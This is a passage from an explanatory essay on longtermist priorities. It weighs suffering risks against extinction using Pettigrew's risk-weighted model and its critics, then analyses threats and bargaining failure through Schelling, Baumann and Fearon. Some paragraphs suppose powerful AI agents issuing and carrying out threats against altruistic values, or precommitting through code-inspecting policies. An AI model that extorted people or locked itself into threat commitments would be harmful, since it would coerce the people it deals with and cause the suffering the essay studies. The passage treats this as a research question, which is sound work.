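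| Chance of a terrible future, given survival | Equal fractional cuts favour s-risk work if B/G exceeds | Survival is bad in expectation if B/G exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 |
| One in a million | 99,999 | 999,999 |

Someone who thinks a terrible future has a 1 per cent chance, and would be 20 times as bad as a good future would be good, should prefer to work on preventing the terrible future but still be glad if others prevent extinction. If she lowered her estimate to 0.1 per cent, she would switch to preventing extinction, even though her moral views had not changed.

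### The case for putting s-risks first

DiGiovanni acknowledges that the low probability of the worst s-risks limits the value of preventing them, at least for people who expect a spacefaring civilisation to be very good. The case for prioritising them depends largely on how much additional effort would achieve.

One argument, which DiGiovanni takes from Althaus and Gloor, is that far fewer people work on s-risks than on extinction, so the best opportunities are less likely to be gone. Suppose that one field spends £10 million a year and the other £1 billion, and that each doubling of a budget removes the same fraction of a risk. An extra £1 million raises the small budget by 10 per cent and the large one by 0.1 per cent, so it removes roughly a hundred times as large a share of the neglected risk. With B = G and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, that advantage would be enough for s-risk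 work to beat extinction work if s were one in a thousand, but not if it were one in ten thousand. The budgets are invented and real fields may not follow the doubling rule, but the example suggests that neglect can make up for a fairly large, though not unlimited, difference in probability.

S-risks may also be less neglected than they look. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation. Reducing it arguably reduces s-risks, and many people already work on it because they want better government.

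Another argument for prioritizing s-risks is that people with very different values can agree on reducing them. DiGiovanni notes that most moral views hold that severe suffering is bad but disagree about what is good. A donor who is unsure which view is right might therefore put s-risks first even if her favourite theory doesn't. This seems a good reason to include s-risk work among one's priorities, but a weaker reason to rank it above everything else, because even if s-risk work is mildly good under a given theory, some alternative may be far better under the same theory.

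Moral uncertainty can also favour preventing extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that survival preserves *option value*, since our descendants can think further about ethics and act on what they learn. DiGiovanni replies that futures with s-risks tend to be ones in which typical human values have lost control. Even if people keep control, they might settle distant star systems before they have finished reflecting, and then be too far apart to coordinate. The argument from option value is strongest if the people who discover a mistake can correct it, and much weaker for a future run by a dictator or by machines that don't care.

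### How good is survival likely to be?

If survival were bad in expectation, lowering extinction risk would do harm. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) combine several arguments about whether it would. They consider how humans and animals fare today, what future agents will want, who else might settle space, and what other effects efforts to reduce extinction risk have. They warn against relying on simple extrapolation from the present. They think nearly all the expected value or disvalue lies in futures where humans or their descendants settle space, because those futures contain by far the most beings.

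Extrapolating from the present doesn't give a clear answer. Most people seem satisfied with their lives, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that intense enough misery among the worst off could outweigh that. Including animals makes the total much harder to judge. By their figures, there are three or four times as many farmed land animals as humans, about 13 times as many farmed fish, and 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates. They think factory-farmed animals probably have bad lives overall, and that wild animals may too. They also expect animals to become less numerous relative to humans, as people replace meat with cheaper alternatives and wild populations shrink.

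Brauner and Grosse-Holz's mathematical model gives space settlement a positive value if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative value if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. For example, 10,000 small animals, each with a millionth as many neurons as a human, would together count for a hundredth of a human by the first method and ten humans by the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that changing some of their other assumptions, in which they also have little confidence, could reverse the result again, so neither answer deserves much confidence.

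They place more weight on what future agents will want. These agents will probably value some of what we value, or things we are indifferent to, and they seem very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad. If they have the power to get what they want, good outcomes should be more common than terrible ones. Like Yudkowsky's argument, this is a stronger reason to doubt deliberate torment than to doubt harmful side effects, such as the factory farming that Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention. Preferring good things also doesn't guarantee that people will get them. DiGiovanni suggests that a utopia may need many conditions to hold at once, whereas a massive increase in suffering is a relatively simple condition.

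They also adjust the score for extinction, because others might settle space if humanity died out. These could be another species that evolves later, aliens, or an uncontrolled AI that humans had built. Suppose someone with a strong aversion to suffering scores the expected human future at −1 and the expected nonhuman future at −x. If the chance that nonhumans take our place is p, extinction scores −px, and survival is better only if px is more than 1. With a one in four chance of replacement, the nonhuman future would have to be more than four times as bad as the human one. It's hard to see what evidence could establish a ratio like that, since we know of only one civilisation. There might also be suffering elsewhere that our descendants could relieve if they wanted to.

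Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that efforts to prevent extinction often prevent lesser catastrophes and encourage countries to cooperate, both of which would probably improve the future if humanity survives. They conclude that the expected value of such efforts is positive on most consequentialist views, ranging from neutral on some to extremely positive on others. They think the option value is small because malicious or indifferent agents would make worse decisions than we would, which is much the same reason DiGiovanni gives.

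Their conclusion is plausible for anyone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight. For someone who gives suffering far more weight, it depends heavily on claims about aliens and cosmic rescues that have very little evidence behind them. In either case, even if preventing extinction does some good, s-risk work might do more. Both have positive value in the example with B = G.

The ratio B/G also depends on how much extreme suffering or extreme happiness a civilisation could produce with the same resources. In animals like us, the worst pain may well be more intense than the greatest pleasure, because a serious injury can end an animal's chances of breeding, while a good meal rarely matters as much. A designed mind needn't have this imbalance. If the same energy could support equally intense states of either kind, a universe devoted to suffering would be about as bad as one devoted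 to happiness would be good. But a civilisation may not be equally likely to put its full effort into each. People might deliberately devote all their resources to happiness, while suffering that arises as a by-product might use only 1 per cent of them. B would then be about a hundredth of G, if the rest of that future were worth nothing. If suffering could instead be ten times as intense per unit of energy, and someone deliberately devoted all of a civilisation's resources to it, B would be ten times G, and the table's 1 per cent row would favour s-risk work.

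### Pettigrew's four futures

Expected value gives a future with a one in a million chance one millionth of its full weight. A cautious person may want to give the worst outcomes more weight than that. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022; published in *The Monist* in 2024) that fairly modest caution can reverse the case for preventing extinction.

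He measures value in units of one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and considers four futures:

| Future | What happens | Utility | Chance at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long happy** | Ten billion people at a time live superb lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Middling** | Humanity lasts a long time at a mediocre level, or a shorter time at a higher one | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
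| **Extinction** | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| **Long miserable** | Ten billion people at a time suffer unremittingly for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

Extinction scores slightly above zero because people live mediocre lives in the century before it. Pettigrew assumes the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, an assumption he says is popular among people who favour work on the long-term future.

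A donor can leave things as they are or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. The Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. (Pettigrew writes "one in ten thousand" at one point, but his formulas use 1 in 100,000, which reproduces his result.)

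A gift to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the long happy future very slightly more likely, which adds about 1,010 million units in expectation. It also makes the long miserable future more likely, which subtracts about 10 million, and the middling futures add 1 million. The total gain is about a billion units. For comparison, saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add around 7,000 years of life, at a lower level of pleasure.

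Even without any caution, extinction and s-risks are on a par in this model if effort removes an equal share of each, although extinction is 100,000 times as likely. The Fund's gift removes a thousandth of the extinction risk. A gift that removed a thousandth of the chance of the long miserable future, and turned it into a middling one, would lower that chance by 1 in 10 billion and produce about the same gain, a billion units. The gains are similar because survival in this model almost always leads to a middling future, which is worth very little next to the two extremes. People who expect an ordinary surviving future to be close to the best possible one would assign it a much higher utility, and preventing extinction would then matter far more.

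### Giving worse outcomes more weight

Pettigrew replaces expected utility with *risk-weighted expected utility*, a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. His example is a birdwatcher called Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one reserve she is sure to see 49. At the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but it seems perfectly reasonable for her to choose the first.

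Buchak's rule allows this. Begin with the worst result an option could have, then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the formula is

u₁ + R(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(chance of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function R describes the chooser's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Pettigrew uses R(p) = pᵏ, where a k above 1 represents a risk-averse chooser. With k = 1.5, an even chance gets a weight of about 0.35, so the gamble on 100 birds is worth about 35 to Sheila and she takes the certain 49.

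We can apply the same rule to the gift that lowers extinction risk. The table shows how much each future contributes to the gain or loss, in millions of units.

| | k = 1 (expected utility) | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Long happy** | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| **Middling** | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| **Long miserable** | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| **Total** | +1,001 | −8.9 |

At k = 1.5, giving to the Happy Future Fund does harm by this measure, and the Quiet End Foundation becomes the best choice. On Pettigrew's own numbers, the reversal happens at about k = 1.41, below the 1.5 he claims. If we leave the middling futures aside, the gain from the happy future and the loss from the miserable one balance when (10⁻⁵)ᵏ = 10⁻⁷, which gives k = 1.4. The small benefit from the middling futures raises this slightly. This level of risk aversion is not extreme, since someone who had it would take a certain 38 birds over an even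 chance of 100.

Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to give money to end humanity. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw and hopes people will think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions. Many readers will take the result as evidence that something is wrong with the premises.

He does show that several of the premises can change without affecting the verdict. With k at 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation beats the Happy Future Fund whatever the initial chance of extinction. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't help the Fund, since they would make the miserable future worse as well as the happy one better. Art, knowledge and other achievements could restore the case for survival if they added value to the happy future and nothing made the miserable one comparably worse. They would need to make the happy future more than about two and a half times as good at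 k = 1.5, and more than about eight times as good at k = 1.6.

The result is less stable if both charities also spend some of their money on improving the future in case humanity survives. At k = 1.5, a small improvement is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead, but at k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation can win even when the improvement is quite large.

### How much caution is reasonable?

The reversal depends heavily on the choice of a power curve. At k = 1.41, the weight on the miserable future rises by only about 41 per cent, while the weight on the happy future falls by a factor of about 110, because raising a number as small as 1 in 100,000 to that power makes it much smaller. So the reversal happens mainly because the rule gives almost no weight to the small chance of a wonderful future, and owes little to extra concern about misery.

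Another curve can give almost the same result for Sheila's choice but the opposite result for humanity. Let R(p) be the average of p and p². An even chance then gets a weight of 0.375, so Sheila would value the gamble at 37.5 birds, almost the same as with k = 1.41. But this curve only halves the weight on the happy future and raises the weight on the miserable one by half. The gift to prevent extinction now gains about 490 million units. Pettigrew's checks all use curves of the form pᵏ, so they don't cover this possibility. People's choices about chances of 1 in 2 or 1 in 10 can't show which curve they ought to use for a chance of 1 in 100,000. It would also be odd to defend steep discounting on the ground that such tiny probabilities deserve little trust, and then rest the conclusion on a chance of 1 in 10 million.

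In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, their reply to Pettigrew in *The Monist*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) describe a stranger effect of the rule. They imagine two planets, ours and a neighbour, with a 30 per cent chance that both become dystopias and a 70 per cent chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100, and an extinct planet 0. With k = 2, letting one planet's future unfold is worth −2, so a chooser who follows the rule would prefer that the planet went extinct.

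Humanity can die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it reach the neighbouring planet and prevent a civilisation there as well. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting might allow humanity to prevent a second gamble that the rule also counts as unacceptable. The possibility of emptying both planets lowers the chance of the best outcome, the neighbouring utopia, from 70 per cent to 35 per cent. Because the rule squares this chance, the outcome's weight falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, and the reduced chance of dystopia doesn't make up for the loss.

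Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong reason to reject the rule. But it shows that avoiding risk is different from avoiding suffering, because someone who wanted above all to prevent suffering would have a reason to wait, and a follower of this rule might not.

### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Pettigrew also makes an argument for people who aren't risk-averse themselves. In his example, a climber leading a group of eight up a mountain has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, she will take everyone with her. They all value the summit and fear injury equally, but three of them are cautious enough to want to go down. Pettigrew thinks she should go down, even though the majority would go on. He infers that when we might harm other people, we should combine their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to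 the cautious ones.

Buchak has proposed a stronger rule. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as the most cautious reasonable person would. According to Mogensen, she thinks this should especially guide decisions that mostly affect future people, such as those about climate change. Pettigrew finds the rule too strict, because it would forbid a gamble even when we have excellent evidence that the person would welcome it. But he thinks the evidence shows most people are risk-averse, and he expects that to continue, so even his weaker version might give everyone a reason to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

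Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk matter in this way. If caution is only a person's own judgement about how to pursue her goals, we have little reason to adopt it when we act for her benefit, unless we are her representative. If caution instead reflects what is really in her interest, a puzzle follows. Buchak's rule lets someone prefer a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of a large benefit, a 1 per cent chance of nothing and a 98 per cent chance of the small one. The same person may also prefer a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. Suppose that Ann and Bob both have these preferences, and that we must choose between two policies:

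| | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First policy: Ann** | Small | Small | Small |
| **First policy: Bob** | Large | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Second policy: Ann** | Large | Nothing | Small |
| **Second policy: Bob** | Small | Small | Nothing |

Ann and Bob each prefer the first policy. But both policies have a 1 per cent chance of giving one person a large benefit and the other a small one, and a 99 per cent chance of giving one person a small benefit and the other nothing. An impartial policymaker who doesn't mind who gets which benefit should be indifferent between the policies. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably don't track people's interests. They admit that someone could reject this kind of impartiality instead.

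They also explain the climbing case differently. Perhaps the leader should go down because she has a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. That would explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Their explanation seems at least as natural as Pettigrew's, and it gives us no reason to adopt anyone else's attitude to risk. The duty might still pose a problem for choices about the future, because people who don't exist yet can't consent to the risk of a miserable life.

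Another difficulty is that our actions affect who will exist, and so can affect how cautious future people are. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk will count against her choice, because risk aversion favours waiting and love of risk favours the gamble.

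We could judge each option by the risk attitude of the child it would produce, but this has odd results too. Suppose a child would face nearly the same gamble in a suburb or a city, but with slightly better outcomes in the suburb. The child would grow up cautious in the suburb and bold in the city. The gamble rates higher by the bold child's standard, so by this rule the parent should move to the city, even though every outcome there is slightly worse.

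Pettigrew tries to avoid such problems by considering only cases where every population that might exist would reject the risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that condition is unlikely to hold, and that the puzzles would return anyway if some populations were more cautious than others. Their objections seem strong enough to defeat the claim that everyone should choose as a cautious person would, but they don't defeat the narrower claim about a risk-averse donor who applies her own attitude.

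### Improving the future instead of ending it

That donor still has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that she could work against things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If two efforts reduce the chance of the long miserable future equally, the one that makes a middling or happy future more likely is better than the one that makes extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk.

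On Pettigrew's numbers, a gift to the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction and so reduces the chance of the long miserable future by about one part in 100,000. At k = 1.5 that reduction is worth 15 million units, but the gift also makes the happy and middling futures less likely, so the net gain is 9 million. A project that reduced the chance of the miserable future by the same proportion, but produced a middling future instead of extinction, would gain the full 15 million. It would still do better than the Foundation if it were only 60 per cent as effective against misery.

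A supporter of extinction could reply that totalitarianism and cruelty might return however often people defeat them, while extinction is permanent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that a peaceful end isn't available. Most people want children or sex, and even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, accepts that it won't succeed, because everyone would have to take part and there could be no accidents. The realistic ways of hastening extinction would be violent or reckless, and many attempts would leave survivors in a world with more war, a ruined climate or machines beyond human control. In Pettigrew's model, if such an attempt undid even 60 per cent of the tiny reduction in the chance of the miserable future, the risk-averse donor would gain nothing.

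## Why would anyone threaten to cause suffering, and then do it?

Few agents want suffering for its own sake, but an agent that is indifferent to it can still gain by threatening to cause it if others want to prevent it.

### When a threat pays

A threat consists of a demand, a harm that will follow if the target refuses, and a cost that the threatener will bear in inflicting the harm. The economist Thomas Schelling set out how threats work in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He uses the word "threat" only for an act that the threatener would rather not carry out once the target has refused. For example, a householder makes a threat when she tells a trespasser that she will shoot him, which she would rather not do, but she only gives a warning when she says she will call the police, because she would want to call them anyway.

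Suppose a gang holds some prisoners and demands money from a relief organisation. If the organisation refuses, the gang will torture the prisoners. The gang doesn't enjoy torturing them, and doing it takes a little time and effort. The numbers below are invented, and the two columns needn't use the same units.

| | Gang | Relief organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0 | 0 |
| **Organisation pays** | 10 | −10 |
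| **Organisation refuses, gang carries out the threat** | −1 | −200 |
| **Organisation refuses, gang backs down** | 0 | 0 |

Let D be the gang's gain if the organisation pays, c the cost of carrying out the threat, and q the chance that the organisation pays. If the gang is sure to follow through after a refusal, the threat is worth making when

qD > (1 − q)c

which is the same as q > c/(D + c). With D = 10 and c = 1, the threat pays if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. At 10 per cent, the gang expects to gain 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. If it made the same threat to a hundred organisations, it would collect 100 from the ten that paid, spend 90 on punishing the ninety that refused, and come out 10 ahead. The ninety would together have lost 18,000 by their own reckoning, and the prisoners would have gone through ninety rounds of torture.

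Schelling derives the same condition using different notation. He also explains why a sensible threatener should expect some refusals. The threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, or the message may not get through. The target may have made a binding promise to someone else, or may be unable to comply for reasons the threatener doesn't know about. A threat can therefore end in harm even when both sides reason well with the information they have.

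### Why the threatener picks what the target minds most

The organisation's loss of 200 affects the gang's sum only through q. Paying costs the organisation 10, so it should pay if it thinks the chance that the gang will follow through is more than 10/200, or 5 per cent. That threshold would rise to 20 per cent if the organisation minded the torture only a quarter as much (a loss of 50), and fall to half a per cent if it minded ten times as much (a loss of 2,000). A target that doubts the gang will follow through may therefore refuse to pay under a milder threat but pay under a worse one.

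The gang therefore looks for something easy to do that the organisation hates. An organisation that cared only about its bank balance would not pay to protect the prisoners, so the gang would have no reason to hurt them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who cares about money but cares more about staying alive, so an extortionist threatens to kill her. If Alice cared most about preventing strangers from suffering, a clever extortionist would threaten to make them suffer.

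Schelling quotes a case from Mountstuart Elphinstone's *History of India*. The Bhats and Charans of western India were bards whom people regarded as sacred, and they escorted treasure through country where a strong armed guard would not have been enough. If robbers approached, a bard threatened to gash his own limbs and, as a last resort, to stab himself in the heart or behead his own child. This hardly hurt the robbers physically, but they dreaded being responsible for shedding a bard's blood, and most gave way. According to Elphinstone, the bards never hesitated to die when a threat failed.

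The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing s-risks, went much further in the 2019 preface to its research agenda, suggesting that threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. These threats could be made by powerful AI agents or by people with AI's help. One reader commented that conflict and executed threats are the most plausible route to the worst s-risks, because an amoral AI would have little other reason to make people suffer when it could let them cease to exist. This is a good argument about deliberate suffering, but it doesn't cover suffering caused as a side effect, and it includes no probability estimate. The preface cites the Cold War as an example of the danger, but neither superpower carried out its threat of all-out nuclear war.

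A post on Baumann's website, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, shows how the size of a demand affects both sides' decisions. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can spend $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. If she demands $1,000, she needs Bob to pay more than one time in three to come out ahead on average, and Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will press the button. If she demands $9,000, she needs him to pay only about one time in nineteen, but he should refuse unless he is at least 90 per cent sure that she will press it. If Bob's only asset were a PhD, Alice would have nothing worth demanding, because he couldn't transfer it to her.

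The post suggests that extortion works well only if carrying out the threat would also hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagrees. In his example, someone threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast, and he gets the toast if you know he has arranged things so that he would have to do it. Comparing the two losses also requires measuring two people's welfare on a common scale, which the gang's condition doesn't require. Schelling seems right about threats that the threatener has already bound himself to carry out. If he hasn't bound himself, the threat is easier to believe when carrying it out would hurt him little, which may be why the comparison seems important.

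### Is there a limit to the size of a threat?

In his 1956 essay, Schelling says that no threat is too large unless its size makes it hard to believe. People wouldn't believe a government that threatened nuclear destruction for illegal parking, but if they did, nobody would park illegally and the government would never have to carry out the threat.

His book adds that a threat can fail even when it is believed, which gives the threatener a reason for restraint if inflicting a worse harm would also mean a larger loss for him. Suppose the gang would lose 90 by torturing the prisoners, because a local militia would take revenge, and the organisation has an 80 per cent chance of paying. A threat of certain torture is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 to the gang, so it shouldn't make one. But it could bind itself to a lottery in which a refusal leads to torture only one time in ten. The organisation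 would still do better to pay 10 than to face an expected loss of 20. If the chance of payment stays at 80 per cent, the gang now expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 90 = 6.2.

This selfish reason to threaten less nearly disappears when the threatener loses little by causing terrible suffering. If the gang loses 1 by torturing, switching from certain torture to the lottery gains it only 0.18. It would lose more than that if the milder threat lowered q by even two percentage points.

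### Why anyone would believe a threat

Once the organisation has refused, torturing the prisoners lowers the gang's payoff by 1, so a gang that cares only about the payoffs in the table would back down. The organisation can foresee this, so it should refuse. The gang can foresee the refusal, so it shouldn't make the threat. Schelling argues that the threatener must therefore change his own situation in advance, so that after a refusal he either can't back down or doesn't want to.

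A driver can do this by going too fast to stop and letting the other driver see it. A threatener can also arrange to suffer a penalty for backing down. If the gang's leader would lose 2 in standing among his followers by letting a refusal pass, he would rather lose 1 by carrying out the threat. If the penalty were less than 1, he would rather back down, and if the organisation knew that, it could safely refuse.

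Reputation works in much the same way when the threatener expects to make more threats. Suppose that if the gang backed down once, nobody would ever believe it again. If half of its future targets are likely to pay, each later threat is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, so expecting to make even one more justifies spending 1 to carry out this one. If only a tenth are likely to pay, each later threat is worth 0.1, and the gang needs to expect more than ten of them. A threatener who expects to make many more threats therefore has more reason to follow through than one who is making his last. Schelling suggests that he can also split a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the first few punishments show the target what to expect from the rest.

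Another solution is to hand the decision to somebody else. Schelling mentions giving the power to punish to sadists, who will want to use it. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation in later cases. The threatener could also hire an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and loses nothing by doing so. Software that nobody can switch off might serve the same purpose. The person who profits from such an arrangement doesn't have to be cruel, or even willing to carry out the threat himself.

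These commitment devices explain why threateners sometimes carry out threats when nobody wants them to any longer. Schelling points out that after a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, because it is the threatener's only remaining reason to act. But if the target had seen beforehand that the threatener could easily back out, it would have had less reason to give in. A commitment that can't be undone therefore makes targets less likely to refuse, but if one does refuse, the harm is certain.

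In some cases the harm begins before the target has decided whether to give in. A successful threat to stop someone from acting may cause no harm, but Schelling observes that threats meant to make someone act often take the form of a punishment that continues until they do. Threats of this kind usually cause some harm even when they succeed. He imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, so that every minute brings some risk of drowning, the other has a good reason to row. Matt's treatment of Greta in *Black Mirror* works the same way, since she has endured months of isolation by the time she gives in.

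### Would a rational target ever give in?

A natural reply is that a rational target would adopt a policy of never giving in. The gang's q would then be zero, and it would make no threats because it would lose 1 on each and gain nothing. Another post on Baumann's site, *Research priorities for preventing threats*, considers the extreme case in which both sides can predict each other perfectly. There would be no harm, because the threatener would make a threat only if he foresaw that the target would pay, and then he wouldn't need to carry it out.

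The policy works in some everyday settings. Schelling mentions banks whose vaults have time locks, and lorries with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and lock. A robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who can't open the vault. Schelling also suggests, not very seriously, that locking up a kidnap victim's friends and family would make ransoms hard to collect. Negotiators can protect themselves by having limited authority. If a country's representatives are authorized to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars, a threat to raise some other tariff won't get their opponents a better deal on cheese.

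A target that could pay but has resolved not to is in a weaker position, because its resolve also has to be credible. Once the gang has bound itself to carry out the threat, refusing costs the organisation 200 and paying costs it 10, so the gang may suspect that the organisation will give in. To deter the gang, the organisation has to convince it that the chance of refusal is more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the gang stood to gain 1,000 instead of 10, the organisation would have to convince it that the chance was more than 99.9 per cent.

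The policy can also fail because of what other targets do. Suppose that 85 out of every 100 relief organisations would refuse whatever happened, the other 15 would pay, and the gang can't tell them apart. A threat then succeeds 15 per cent of the time, which is enough to make it worthwhile. The 85 are threatened too, and see prisoners tortured when they refuse, because the other 15 would have paid. An organisation that would refuse can escape this only by proving that it would, which is hard because those that would pay have every reason to make the same claim.

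Schelling says that a target who is obstinate, or who really doesn't know about the threat, can deter a threatener who hasn't committed himself yet. If the threatener has already committed himself, the target's resolve only ensures that both sides lose. The bank's sign, for example, doesn't help if the robber reads it after giving his detonator to an accomplice he can't reach.

Finally, a threatener may follow a fixed policy of making threats and carrying them out, without considering how the target is likely to respond. A reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* describes a program that could inspect another program's source code but is designed not to, and that makes threats whether or not the other is committed to never giving in. This policy would be foolish if every target had already irreversibly committed to refusing. But if the targets learn of it before they settle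 their own policies, they do better to give in, and the program benefits from not inspecting their code. Each side therefore wants to set its policy first, which can lead to a commitment race. A threatener might also develop this policy as a habit because threats worked on the people it dealt with before, and keep following it with people who never give in.

So the claim that no rational agent ever carries out a threat depends on accurate prediction and on a threatener who responds to what he predicts. Machines that can inspect each other could meet both conditions more easily than people can. The same reader doubts this, because real AI systems would be very complicated and it might be hard to prove anything definite about what they will do.

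A policy of refusing to give in can be worth having even if it sometimes fails to deter the gang. If giving in means a certain loss of 10, and refusing means a loss of 200 whenever deterrence fails, refusing is better as long as the policy fails less than 5 per cent of the time. The case for refusing is stronger if each payment encourages more demands. But an organisation that would lose 2,000 needs a policy that fails less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The gang also knows that refusing is riskiest for the agents who mind the harm most.

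Baumann also worries that threateners, who lose if refusal becomes common, might try to discourage it by punishing anyone who adopts it as a policy. The punishment would target whatever the refuser cares about most. He thinks firm refusal may still be worthwhile, but this risk is one reason he prefers to look for ways of redirecting threats, such as surrogate goals, that don't make threateners worse off.

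### Threats, offers and punishments

An agent that refuses threats needs a way to tell what counts as a threat. If it treated every hard bargain as extortion, it would turn down a lot of good deals, and if it defined extortion too narrowly, it would be easy to exploit.

A simple test for telling a threat from an offer is to compare the outcome of refusal with what would have happened if the two parties had never met. A homeowner who won't sell for less than $300,000 leaves an unwilling buyer no worse off than before, so she is making an offer. The gang leaves the organisation much worse off, so it is making a threat. But it isn't always clear what to compare refusal with. If a country that has sent food aid for twenty years says it will stop unless the recipient changes its laws, refusal leaves the recipient worse off than last year, though perhaps no worse off than if there had never been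 any aid. Similarly, a strike hurts an employer compared with a normal week but not compared with having no workers. Schelling counts a costly strike called over a few cents an hour as a threat, but many union members would say they are just declining to sell their labour at that price.

Another test is what the first party would do if it couldn't influence the second. A farmer who would dam a stream anyway, to water his own fields, can reasonably ask his neighbour downstream to pay him not to. If his only use for the dam is to extract money, he is making a threat. This test seems to better identify what makes something a threat, but it depends on motives that outsiders may not be able to see. A threatener can also change the result by giving himself a reason to act. Schelling notes that when someone binds himself first and tells the target afterwards, telling the target is really a warning,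 since by then he is truthfully reporting what he has a reason to do. The farmer could plant thirsty crops that he has no other use for, and then truthfully say that he needs the water.

Punishment is even harder to separate from extortion because it has the same structure. The state demands that people not steal, threatens to imprison them if they do, and pays for the prisons. Imprisoning a thief doesn't undo the theft. The prospect of prison deters thieves for the same reason that the prospect of torture influences the relief organisation. Schelling says that the threats behind law enforcement, deterrence and extortion can all work even if the threatener doesn't have less to lose than the target.

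Laws against extortion use the same structure, threatening punishment to prevent threats. *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that illegality may be the most important thing preventing extortion today. Suppose that making a threat, whether or not it succeeds, brings the gang an expected penalty of 5. Making the threat is then worthwhile only if 10q exceeds (1 − q) + 5, which requires q to be above 6/11, or about 55 per cent, instead of 9 per cent. Someone who refused on principle to respond to any threat would also ignore the threat of legal punishment, which we generally don't want.

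The law's threat differs from the gang's because the thief has no right to steal and the gang has no right to the money. Baumann therefore writes of preventing "illegitimate" threats. The word is reasonable, but the disagreement then becomes one about who is entitled to what. Baumann also says it is quite difficult to distinguish threats from trade that benefits both sides. Even a perfect understanding of game theory wouldn't settle every case, because the payoffs don't show who owns what.

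Suppose two countries share a river. The upstream country says it will build a dam to divert the water unless its neighbour pays, and regards this as charging for something it owns. The downstream country believes it has a right to the river, regards the demand as extortion, and says it will bomb any dam. The upstream country regards that threat as extortion too. If both have sincerely resolved never to give in to an illegitimate threat, the upstream country builds the dam and the downstream country bombs it.

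## Why might bargaining fail when every side loses by it?

The two countries on the river would both have done better to agree on a price for the water than to build a dam and bomb it. Wars are puzzling for the same reason. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, so they have a reason to look for a settlement that avoids it, and he asks what stops them from finding one. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, compares this to an old puzzle in economics about strikes, which cost both workers and employers money.

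### Why there is nearly always a deal to be had

Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Country A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would do damage worth 20 to each side. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. Both would prefer any division that gives A more than 40 and less than 80. The gap between those two figures equals the total damage to both sides, so as long as war does some damage, both sides will prefer some division to war.

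Fearon argues that several popular explanations of war, even if true, don't show why the two sides didn't agree on terms that would have left them both better off. Some scholars say, for example, that wars happen because no world government can prevent them, or because a leader expects the gains to outweigh the losses. Fearon sets aside leaders who reason badly. He also sets aside leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, although he thinks this matters a great deal in practice. That leaves three possible explanations: private information, promises that nobody can enforce, and prizes that can't be divided.

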